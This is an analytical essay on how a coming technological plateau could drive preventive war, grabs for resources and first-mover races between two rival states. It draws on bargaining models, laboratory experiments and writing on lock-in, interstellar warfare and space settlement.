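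Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works much like a shift in power. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first, which weakens its own position. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, bargaining between patient states breaks down once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points compared with being struck. This could happen at any time, even if neither state was in decline.

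Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that a state can gain from war even if it is not in decline and has no advantage from striking first. Peace lets the two sides share what is available today. But if doing better today also means doing better tomorrow, the gains from winning a war build up over time, and a state that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. This applies to East as much as to West. Although East is rising, it would still have a rival after the freeze, while a victory now would leave it with none.

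The cost of weapons is one source of such gains. As long as both states exist, each has to pay for enough forces to deter the other. If one defeats the other, it can disarm and spend the money on something else. Powell finds that when states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if the fighting would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than the two spend on arms each year. For example, if East and West together spent 8 percent of their resources on their armed forces every year, at least one of them would prefer a war that permanently destroyed 5 percent.

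Powell thinks Eisenhower had this problem in mind when he raised the possibility of preventive war in 1953. Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would push the country into war or some form of dictatorship. The United States paid for deterrence for nearly four more decades without either result, so he seems to have overestimated the danger. A freeze would make the expense truly indefinite, but its size would depend on the cause of the freeze, since two states with very strong defences might be able to stay safe with small forces.

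A longer future can also make states more stubborn in negotiations. In a 1998 article, Fearon modelled bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley quotes Fearon's prediction that damaging standoffs are more likely when leaders discount the future relatively little. The longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth enduring now to get better terms. East and West might both want a treaty dividing the minerals and still fail to sign one before the freeze, because each thinks a slightly larger permanent share is worth another year of deadlock.

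Fearon also said his prediction was hard to test, because so many things affect how much a government values the future. Researchers have therefore turned to laboratory experiments, where they can set the length of the future.

### Experiments with short and long futures

Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war on 72 students, who played in pairs for money. In each round, player A proposed how to split a one-dollar prize, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. If B rejected it, both paid 20 cents, and a lottery decided who received the whole prize for the rest of the game. A had a 30 percent chance of winning this lottery in the first round and 70 percent in every later round. B was therefore in West's position, and rejecting the first offer amounted to a preventive war.

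Half of the students played a game with a 30 percent chance of continuing after each round, and the other half played one with a 70 percent chance. The theory predicts that in the short game A will offer 73 cents in the first round and B will accept, but that in the long game B will reject any first offer, even the whole dollar.

The results went in the predicted direction, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. After the students had gained some experience, they rejected 63 percent of first offers in the long game and 51 percent in the short one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was small partly because many players in the short game made stingy offers, which B had good reason to refuse. Among offers of at least 70 cents, students rejected 61 percent in the long game and 35 percent in the short one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So when A was generous,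 the prospect of a longer future made B considerably more willing to fight. Even so, B accepted about two in five of these offers in the long game, although the theory predicted that B would reject them all and fight.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, used a similar two-stage game and varied the size of the shift in power. They found fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. This supports the other main part of the model, which compares the size of the shift with the cost of fighting.

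McBride and Skaperdas tested whether a long future can cause conflict between equals. Their 72 participants, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between "split" and "flip". If both players chose to split, they shared 100 points equally in every round, but each spent 30 on the equivalent of arms and kept 20. If either chose to flip, a random draw picked a winner. In the first round, the winner gained 40 points and the loser lost 30, because the conflict destroyed part of the prize and both had already paid for arms. In any later round, the winner received all 100 points and no longer paid for arms, while the loser received nothing.

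The researchers set the chance of another round at 0, 50 or 75 percent. The expected payoffs and the results were as follows:

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from conflict | Players choosing conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Conflict is more profitable on average once the chance of another round exceeds one in three, and players chose it far more often above that point than below it. The increase from 63 to 66 percent is too small to mean much. Peace was less common than the choice to split, because either player could start a conflict alone. With a 75 percent chance of another round, about a third of the players chose to split, but both players did so in only 8 percent of pairs.

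This game left out most of what makes war a puzzle. The players couldn't negotiate because the only peaceful option was an equal split, and the same choice earned each of them the most points on average. The result shows that people respond to the value of a lasting advantage when it is given to them in points. It is weaker evidence that they would fail to reach a bargain if they could negotiate. Players did bargain in Tingley's experiment, so it is closer to the case of East and West.

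In both experiments, even the "long" future lasted only three or four rounds on average, since the chance of continuing was 70 or 75 percent, and the losers went home with just a few dollars less. In theory the short horizon shouldn't matter much, because conflict remains the better choice at any longer one. But a government deciding whether to go to war would have to weigh deaths and the possible end of the state, which could easily change how people respond to the same odds.

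There was no sign in the experiments by Tingley and by McBride and Skaperdas that players became more peaceful as they came to understand the game. This seems relevant to governments, which can take advice and think for longer than a student in a laboratory. In Tingley's experiment, the gap between the long and short games grew as players gained experience. McBride and Skaperdas asked their participants afterwards whether they had become more likely to choose conflict as the chance of another round rose, and why. Of the 52 who said yes and gave a reason, two thirds had chosen conflict more often in both of the longer games than in the one-round game, compared with only a fifth of the others. Some may have made up their reasons after the fact.

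## What would and would not freeze at technological maturity

The models and experiments are set up so that power stops shifting after a certain date. For that to happen at technological maturity, three things would have to stop changing: each side's level of technology, how much each side owns, and whether either can take the other's property by force. These could stop changing at very different times.

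### Technology, holdings and force

Suppose East and West both make their last useful discovery in year ten. Most of the inner solar system's minerals would still be in the ground. If the two states had mined 1 percent of them by then, and the total mined doubled every year, they would need almost seven more years to mine the rest. Their shares could change a great deal in that time. Ordinary economic growth could also keep shifting the balance without any new inventions. If East's economy grew by 3 percent a year and West's by 2, East's share of their combined output would rise from 60 to 75 percent in about seventy years. This shift would end when resources ran out, perhaps long after the last discovery.

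East and West might also reach maturity at different times, and over long distances neither could be sure how advanced the other was. Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) applies the lessons of nuclear deterrence to civilisations around different stars. Even if the galaxy held a million of them, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacking force would arrive with information at least 400 years old. It might find a rival centuries more advanced than the one it set out to destroy. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a civilisation travels towards Earth so close to the speed of light that it would see the last 10,000 years of human history pass in less than a year. Such travellers would have a strong motive to hide from young civilisations or destroy them early.

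The ability to take things by force depends on both technology and holdings. Suppose an attacker has to spend some multiple of what the defender spends to win. If East and West hold resources 60 to 40, East can outspend West by a factor of 1.5, so West is safe only if the multiple is above 1.5. At 70 to 30 it has to be above about 2.3, and at 90 to 10 above 9. A slight advantage for defenders would therefore protect equals from each other, but not West from East.

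### MacAskill's case for lasting stability

No past division of power has been permanent, which is a reason to doubt that a future one would be. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that he thinks the main causes of past upheaval could stop operating one after another. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

Some of these causes are internal. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and their subjects rebel. MacAskill argues that advanced AI might let a ruler live indefinitely as a digital mind and staff the state with loyal artificial beings. He imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. AI systems might also enforce a constitution or a treaty between states without drifting from its original meaning.

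New inventions, natural disasters and mistakes have all upset past orders. At technological maturity, new inventions would stop, societies would have learned to predict and manage floods, droughts and epidemics, and superintelligent planning would make rulers less likely to lose power through a blunder. The point about planning is weaker for two rivals than for a single ruler, because better planning would help West avoid losing a province by mistake but would also help East work out how to take it. MacAskill discusses only the first of these effects.

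A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the constitution of a global government could last extremely long because no other state would compete with it. If several powers remain, MacAskill's argument requires defence dominance both in the period before maturity and at maturity. He acknowledges that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers developed countermeasures. At maturity there would be no new countermeasures to discover, so whichever side the final technology favoured would keep its advantage.

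MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space might produce this condition, if star systems proved easy to defend. Much would then depend on how the systems were first allocated. If whoever reached a system first could keep it, the groups strongest when settlement began would stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could still trade systems or give them away, but what each could buy would depend on what it started with.

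He is mainly interested in whether values persist, so parts of the argument would hold even if relative power kept shifting. For example, the internal mechanisms could make the governments of East and West permanent while leaving the border between them open to dispute.

Critics doubt that technology would settle so much. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), which criticises an earlier book by MacAskill, objects that he treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. In *multilateral lock in*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a commenter doubts that competition between several parties can be stable for long, since Europe's warring states eventually stopped fighting and now mostly cooperate. Both objections are about what people choose to do, and they seem right about the freeze itself. If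 East and West merged in year fifty, their separate shares would stop mattering however strong their defences were. But in year three West's government could hardly rely on a later merger, so the prospect would do little to calm it.

### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

In MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, a government uses each secure term in power to obtain another twice as long. Starting with ten years, it would need seventeen terms to cover a million years. If it had a 5 percent chance of losing power in each term, its chance of surviving all seventeen would be only about 42 percent. If it also halved that risk with each new term, its chance would be about 90 percent. So the process leads to indefinite power only if each term is safer than the last. Most of the danger then comes in the first term or two, when a rival would have its best chance to intervene.

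A government can also come to control more the longer it stays in power. In MacAskill's example, a group at first only keeps itself in office and later locks in particular laws. He thinks escape velocity may already be within reach. For example, the American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. He also expects leaders to have new reasons to entrench themselves. Mass surveillance introduced to stop home-made biological weapons would also help a government stay in power, and a ruler who expected to live indefinitely would have more to gain from staying.

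MacAskill cites Hitler and Pol Pot, among others, as evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves. Foreign armies ended both regimes, so a government trying to entrench itself has to secure itself against its rivals as well as its subjects. East might use a brief lead to control the routes to the minerals, use the minerals to build a larger fleet, and use the fleet to keep West on Earth. West's best chance to stop this would be at the first step, possibly years before either side reached maturity. West would also find it hard to tell that step from ordinary commercial expansion, so it might react to many harmless ventures.

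### War between mature civilisations

Whether holdings would be secure at technological maturity depends partly on physics. Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who admits to not being a physicist, imagines a war between civilisations that control the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years apart. Each can use all the energy of its galaxy and has nothing left to invent. They fight with lasers, projectiles travelling close to the speed of light, and invasion ships.

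Distance helps the defender most. An attacker aims a laser using light that left the target long ago, and the target has moved again by the time the beam arrives. A projectile arrives later than the light from its launch, and a defender who sees that light can use the time in between to respond.

| Distance | Age of aiming information when a laser beam arrives | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
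|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 9 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

A laser gives no warning at all. Millidge estimates that a galaxy's stars could together focus 10^35 watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, which the beam would deliver in roughly a thousandth of a second. Small, unpredictable movements make a distant target much harder to hit. Suppose an attacker about 2.5 million light years away aims at a space habitat, and the habitat changes its sideways speed by one metre per second just after the light used for aiming has left it. Ignoring gravity, the beam would miss by about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Covering the area where the habitat might be would take more than 10^17 shots with a beam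 300 kilometres in radius, compared with fewer than a million for an attacker at Alpha Centauri.

Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilisation to abandon fixed targets. Such a civilisation would draw the hydrogen out of its stars and distribute it as fuel to billions of habitats on irregular orbits. This would waste some energy and slow communication, so the scattered population would think and coordinate more slowly than a dense one.

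Projectiles can hit moving targets because they carry sensors and steer as they approach. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne at three quarters of the speed of light carries the energy of 11 billion tonnes of TNT, more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined. But a defender can deflect the projectile instead of absorbing that energy. If it is still a light year away, changing its sideways speed by about 20 centimetres per second will make it miss a planet the size of Earth. The projectile could steer back, so the defender also has to blind its sensors or keep pushing until it runs out of fuel, and lasers powered by a star can keep firing long after that.

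Attackers could send projectiles that are cold and dark, hide them among decoys, or have each one split into many small warheads near the target. Defenders could spread telescopes over vast distances and use clouds of dust to make fast objects glow. Millidge thinks this contest tends to favour the defender but doesn't treat the outcome as certain.

Invasion ships have to stop at their destination, and the fuel they must carry to do so increases steeply with their speed. If exhaust left the engine at 10 percent of light speed, a ship braking from 90 percent of light speed would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship and cargo. A ship braking from 10 percent of light speed would need less than two tonnes. The exhaust would also point at the defenders, who could watch the fleet slow down for thousands of years.

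Ships might be able to brake without fuel, but only if they travelled much more slowly. *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (Heller and Hippke, 2017) calculates that starlight could stop a very light sail carrying a 10-gram payload and arriving at up to 4.6 percent of light speed. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) finds that a magnetic field pushing against the thin gas between stars could stop a payload of a tonne or more at 1/300 of light speed, but doubts that fast probes could slow down by any method. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017) describes the requirements for magnetic braking as daunting and earlier estimates as optimistic. A mature civilisation might do much better than these designs, but at 1/300 of light speed a trip to Andromeda would take 750 million years. A trip to Alpha Centauri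 would take about 1,300 years, which might be acceptable to rulers who expected to live for ever.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would use up more mass and energy than it could gain by conquering a galaxy. Holding the galaxy permanently would not make up the loss, because its fuel is a fixed stock, whereas a conquered province produces income every year. Wiblin, who presented the analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, infers that a settlement phase of a few million years would decide who owns most of the universe in the long run, because whoever settles a galaxy first would probably keep it.

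### The case for the attacker

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Colder Wars*, argues instead that war between star systems would favour the attacker. An attack could come from any direction, destroy a whole planet, and arrive soon after the news of its launch. Shattering an incoming moon wouldn't help, because the fragments would keep coming at the same speed. An asteroid could carry lasers to fight off the defenders, who would have to stop it completely, while it would only have to survive until impact.

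Some of these attacks would take far more energy than others. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take all the energy the Sun emits in about 25,000 years, and Gwern accepts that the target might see so large an effort in time to respond. Accelerating a comet the size of Halley's to that speed would take only about two hours of the Sun's output. If the defender shattered the comet, the fragments would keep coming, but a defender who noticed the comet early enough could push it aside instead. Gwern admits it is unclear which side would have the advantage and argues from the pessimistic assumption.

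The two essays agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gwern considers attacks on planets, whose positions an attacker can predict centuries ahead. Millidge also considers planets extremely vulnerable, and finds a strong defensive advantage only for civilisations that have scattered, prepared, and are separated from an equal enemy by intergalactic distances. Millidge expects defenders to have only a small advantage between neighbouring star systems.

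This is a problem for MacAskill's argument, which relies on defence dominance between star systems. A small defensive advantage would probably not protect a 40 percent share from a 60 percent one, let alone a share that had fallen to 30 percent. A state that depended on trade between its settlements might also sign away some that no attacker could conquer. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*, vast distances and energy requirements make a full assault difficult in an interplanetary war, but the two sides could bomb cargo ships, jam radio signals and cut off supplies until one gave in.

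Fear of retaliation could still protect holdings that defences could not. In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and provokes no third party. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each condition, the chance that at least one fails is about 19 percent. At 90 percent, it is about 34 percent. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, although good intelligence would make several of them more likely at once. It also leaves out the danger of waiting. A government that believed it had a one in three chance of being destroyed if it waited might accept a 19 percent risk. Korhonen thinks civilisations confined to one or a few worlds have the most reason to strike, because a single attack could destroy them.

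Gwern doubts that retaliation would work in space, because an attacker could use a comet from the victim's own system and leave no clue to where the attack came from. That would matter if there were dozens of powers, but with only two, East would know whom to blame.

### What this means for grabs and attacks

Security determines how much a permanent claim is worth. Suppose a claim yields 1 unit a year, and its owner has some chance each year of losing it for good. Its approximate value today is:

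| Chance of losing the claim each year | Value at a 3% discount rate | Value at a 0.1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 25 | 91 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |

If East and West expect strong defences, each has good reason to grab the minerals early, because it can expect to keep them. Caring more about the distant future makes that reason much stronger. If they expect offence to dominate, a grab is worth much less, because the other side may take the minerals later. Caring more about the distant future then adds almost nothing to the value of a grab.

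An attack could then be worth more than a grab. If East were the only threat to West's holdings, defeating East would secure everything West already had. At the lower discount rate, each holding that had faced a 10 percent annual risk would become a hundred times more valuable. East could make the same calculation. Offence dominance could therefore lead to a freeze in a different way, with one side winning and nobody left to challenge it. The threat of retaliation might prevent that, but each side's standing would then depend on both sides continuing to fear it.

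The most dangerous sequence would be for attackers to have the advantage before maturity and defenders to have it afterwards. West could take East's territory before maturity, and East could not take it back afterwards. Millidge's analysis suggests this order, because young civilisations are crowded onto planets and mature ones can spread out. East and West begin on the same planet, so a defensive advantage based on distance could protect them only after they had spread far apart.

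Neither government would know which of these futures it faced, so each would have to weigh them. In the earlier example, where attacking a province cost 15 units, West needed nearly a three in four chance of success at a 3 percent discount rate, assuming the result would last. If West thinks a freeze is as likely as not, and expects a 10 percent annual risk of losing any province without one, it needs about an 87 percent chance of success. If it thinks a freeze has only a one in ten chance, attacking isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent, a much more patient West would still attack given that one in ten chance of a freeze, provided it had a 57 percent chance of winning. Doubt about a freeze matters less when a grab costs little. Claiming some of the minerals, at a cost of 2 units for a yield of 1 unit a year, would be worthwhile at either discount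 rate, even if West thought no freeze would ever come.

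## Whose window closes, and the race for unclaimed resources

In the examples so far, West has been the side in decline. A technological plateau could put East in that position instead. East's lead in technology will disappear once East has nothing left to discover and West has copied East's discoveries, so East may want to use the lead to gain a lasting advantage before then.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources. Suppose one country produces 90 percent of the world's output. It will eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries will then catch up. But if it claims the solar system's resources while it still produces 90 percent, its lead in resources will last even after others match its technology. Davidson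 describes the essay as speculative and its conclusions as lightly held.

### What the leader loses by waiting

Suppose East now produces 90 percent of the two states' output because its technology is far better. The two have equal populations and territories, so each will produce 50 percent once West has caught up. Suppose also that each side can claim unowned resources in proportion to its output at the time. East would then get 90 percent of them today, but only half at the plateau. How much this changes East's share of everything depends on how much there is to claim:

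| Unclaimed resources, compared with those on Earth | East's final share if both claim now | East's final share if both claim at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| The same amount | 70% | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 50% |
| A billion times as much | 90% | 50% |

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so the last row is closest to reality if energy is what matters and raw materials don't run short. The two states' holdings on Earth would then hardly affect the result.

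If East's share of output falls by 4 points a year for ten years, East permanently loses 4 percent of the solar system to West with each year it waits. So East has those ten years, until the plateau, to use its lead, and West has to get through them without East doing so. West's relative technology improves throughout, but that will help it little if East has already claimed the resources by the time West catches up.

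The fall to 50 percent depends on ownership on Earth staying equal, and it might not. Davidson asks whether companies in the leading country could gradually buy up most of the world's factories and other physical capital. If East's companies did that, West could match East's technology and still own very little, even if nobody had claimed anything in space.

### How large and lasting a lead could be

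Davidson thinks one country might come to produce 90 percent of world output, far more than any does today, because advanced AI would let an economy turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Suppose East starts with 60 percent of world output and West with 40, and each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. By the time East's output has grown 16-fold, West's will have grown less than threefold, and East will produce 90 percent of the total.

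Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, would first need to raise its share above half. Davidson thinks it plausible that the country leading in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

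Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies, for example, would want to sell their services to German factories, which would put the new machines in Germany. Davidson thinks a leading country could prevent this only with a large and well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. So the copying that would end East's lead at the plateau might also stop East from ever reaching 90 percent.

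In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Copying and catch-up investment narrow these gaps. But wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. If hardware is plentiful, these two feedbacks can make a lead grow when the product of their strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. For example, if both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, two equal feedbacks would each have to be stronger than 0.2. If hardware is scarce, a lead can also grow because the richer bloc invests its extra income in more hardware.

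Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

These proportions depend heavily on the ranges. In roughly five eighths of the runs, Sytsma's settings let AI progress accelerate itself, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. A hundredfold gap appeared in nearly four in five of the runs with self-accelerating progress, but in only about one in twenty of the others. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes a lead last than about how likely a lasting lead is.

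The model also keeps its feedbacks at the same strength for all twenty years, so it has no technological plateau. At a plateau, AI could no longer accelerate its own progress, and a leader would keep only the hardware and other property it had accumulated. This fits Davidson's argument that a lead in technology lasts only if it becomes a lead in holdings.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective option was a package of measures to limit the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. At full strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-accelerating progress, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Starting earlier raised the latter figure to about 25 percent. If West waits for proof that East's lead will last, it may be too late to do much about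 that lead.

### When each side would grab, obstruct or attack

What each side has most reason to do depends on who can make claims before the plateau, and whether those claims will be secure.

| Situation before the plateau | East (90% of output now, 50% later) | West (10% now, 50% later) |
|---|---|---|
| Only East can make secure claims | Grab | Delay East's launches |
| Both can make secure claims | Grab, and obstruct West if that is cheap | Grab at once |
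| Neither can make secure claims | Slow West's progress, or attack | Wait |

If neither side can make secure claims, East is a dominant power facing a steep decline, which is when Copeland expects major wars. But East would decline only to equality, and Eisenhower's United States accepted such a decline without attacking. East could also try to keep its technology secret, which would be less risky than war.

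A secure grab removes East's motive for attacking West. Davidson points out that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without acting aggressively towards anyone. But the grab gives West a motive for attacking East, because West now expects to end up with 10 percent of the solar system instead of 50. West would almost certainly lose an all-out war against a state with nine times its output, but it could gain without winning one. If sabotage of East's launch sites delayed the grab by two years, West's share would rise from 10 to 18 percent. West would have to weigh that gain against East's response.

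A moratorium on claims could achieve the same delay peacefully. *How to make the future better* suggests, for example, restricting the use of space resources once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A rule like this would treat both states alike, but here it would favour West, because East loses 4 points for each year of delay. East would presumably want something in return.

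West's ability to respond also depends on how far behind it is. Davidson considers a country with 60 percent of world output that tries to take nearly everything. Its rivals might foresee that success would let it dominate them, and use their 40 percent to claim their own share or stop the grab. The leader might avoid this by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty. Rivals with only 10 percent could see the same danger but would have much less power to prevent it.

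East might also try to keep West on Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Moorhouse, examines whether a country that had already settled space could fill low orbits with debris to block everyone else. At present, about one launch in two million would end in a collision. A departing rocket runs much less risk than a satellite because it passes through in minutes rather than staying in orbit for years. Even if debris made the trip 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78 percent of rockets would get through.

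A state could make the debris problem worse by releasing huge numbers of millimetre-sized fragments. But fragments that small soon fall back into the atmosphere, so the state would have to keep replacing them, and rockets could carry shields. In the LessWrong discussion *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse thinks a first mover is somewhat more likely to use debris to make catching up expensive than to trap anyone on Earth. The tactic might suit West better than East, because if West isn't ready to launch anyway, it loses little besides its satellites by making launches harder for a few years.

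### Would the first mover take everything?

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system. Suppose that machines in space use what they have claimed to build more machines, so that each side's holdings double at a regular interval until nothing is left. If both sides start with equal investments, the first mover's final share depends on how many doublings it completes before its rival begins:

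| Time for holdings to double | One-month head start | One-year head start | Four-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 53% | 64% |
| 8 months | 52% | 74% | 98% |
| 1 month | 67% | 99.98% | Nearly 100% |

East's 90 percent share assumes that both states start on the same day and so keep the proportions they began with. A smaller state can make up for its size by starting sooner. A ninefold difference in investment equals just over three doublings, so if holdings doubled every eight months, West could match East by starting about two years earlier. But West's machines would have to reproduce as fast as East's, which is a demanding assumption for a state that lags behind.

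JordanStone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, modelled a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The first panels power machines that mine asteroids for the material to make more panels. In one version, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after about 36 years. In another calculation, the first mover's panels cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival starting then would have to spend 80 times the first mover's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if that investment was $500 million.

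Neither result amounts to taking everything. Having five times a rival's energy means having 83 percent of the total, and a large government could find $40 billion if it thought its future depended on it. Making and launching that much equipment in time might be harder, and JordanStone suggests it could be impossible. Longer delays would also cost far more. A rival ten years behind would need more than $16 trillion if growth continued at the model's average pace for the first four years, about one doubling every eight months.

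JordanStone relies on further steps to get from a large lead to complete control. Panels closer to the Sun would shade those farther out, so the two sides might compete for ever closer orbits until their panels overheated, and the side with the better design would win. The first mover might also turn its extra energy into weapons. It would help if nobody noticed what it was doing in the early years, perhaps because it seemed to be an ordinary mining company. JordanStone gives only a 20 percent chance that someone could manage this, and only for a short time.

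Commenters on the forum disputed the timetable. The model builds on a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for dismantling Mercury. That plan allowed five years to make each solar collector. Ignoring limits such as waste heat, one commenter calculated that machines whose mass doubled every month could do the whole job in about four years. JordanStone agreed that five years was extremely conservative and described the post's overall estimate of 20 to 60 years as a subjective opinion.

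The same commenter doubted that anyone would get a one-year head start, because every group with the technology would see the danger of waiting and begin at once. Another thought growth on Earth might settle the contest before it reached space. A third objected that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that the effort to develop it would be larger than the Apollo programme and impossible to hide.

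These disagreements are hard to resolve because few people have studied the engineering. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It identifies only one public study that combines detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In that study, Damon Binder designs a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and estimates that it could double in weeks. If growth in space were that fast, even a few months' head start could decide the outcome. Governments would then have a strong reason to start early and very little time to find out whether a rival had already started.

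### The race beyond the solar system

A race to other stars could be much closer to winner-takes-all. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that start from the same place with the technology of a mature civilisation, and assumes that whoever reaches a destination first can keep it. Each group turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, so the probes can reach a speed of √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

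Suppose East has 60 units of matter, West has 40, and each sends 10 units' worth of probes to the same stars. East's probes then travel at 98.6 percent of the speed of light and West's at 96.8 percent, so East reaches a star 1,000 light years away almost 19 years before West. Because East arrives first at every star, its 60 percent share of resources at home gets it all the resources beyond.

West could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets, but East would do the same if it saw the plan, and would still arrive first. West therefore has to rely on secrecy or unpredictable choices. Extra energy also helps only up to a point, because dust and radiation destroy probes that travel too fast. If both sides can reach the maximum safe speed, East's advantage largely disappears, and each extra probe adds roughly one more chance of winning a target.

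Groups aiming for very distant targets need not hurry to launch before the plateau. Over a billion light years, increasing a probe's speed by one billionth of the speed of light saves about a year, so that improvement is worth a year's wait. Sandberg infers that rational competitors might wait until their technology is mature. Waiting favours whoever is richer at that point, so a weaker group might prefer to launch early and in secret.

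The competition for nearby resources is more urgent. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A weaker group's direct probes would take 361 years, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214. Sandberg calls the stronger group's choice a major strategic mistake, since it could have taken the nearby stars first. For East and West, this makes the minerals of the inner solar system worth more than their own output, because control of those minerals could determine who wins everything farther away.

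### How racing wastes the prize

A race for unclaimed minerals can use up much of their value. Suppose the minerals are worth 100 and East and West each get a share equal to their share of the total spent on claiming them. If either side spends 25, the other does best to spend 25 too. Each then gets half, the same as if they had split the minerals without a race, but together they have spent 50. If whoever spends more takes everything, two equally strong rivals can be expected to spend about 100 in total, the full value of the minerals.

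In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) extends this kind of competition to the settlement of space over many generations. Settlers land at a star, build up resources, and launch ships to other stars. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Hanson assumes that settlers want different things and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest-moving ones to take over the frontier.

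If the settlers at one star build 1,000 ships, 100 might survive at a moderate speed but only one at a much higher speed. The slower settlers would soon have more descendants if the faster ones didn't keep reaching the best systems first. As long as the number of settlers at the front is still growing, some can give up part of that growth for more speed and pull ahead. Hanson therefore finds that settlers at the very front give up all of that growth, so that on average only one of the ships launched from each star survives to found a new settlement.

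He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because resources that take too long to exploit would survive. But settlers who fell behind the frontier would have inherited their ancestors' priorities, so most would try to catch up rather than stay and build lasting civilisations.

Sandberg is less worried about this kind of waste. In Hanson's model, settlers make many short trips, so selection has time to favour the most reckless. Sandberg's probes can travel long distances in one trip, so there are few generations. They also need little fuel compared with what they can reach. The radius of the region that settlers have to harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy per probe. Even at the most extreme speeds Sandberg considers, it is a few hundred times the radius needed for ordinary near-light-speed travel. Wasting a lot is rational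 only if the trips are so dangerous that most probes fail, or if rivals at the speed limit keep betting resources on small chances of winning.

Both accounts concern expansion far beyond the solar system. East and West would be two states competing close to home and controlling their own ships, so Hanson's selection effect would have little time to operate. The simpler calculation, in which they spend at least half of what the minerals are worth, fits them better.

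Sandberg does see a danger in using resources too soon. He cites an earlier argument he co-wrote that a civilisation could get up to 10^30 times as much value from the same resources by saving them for the very distant future. If East and West used up the minerals quickly to deny them to each other, they might lose more by using them early than by spending fuel on the race.

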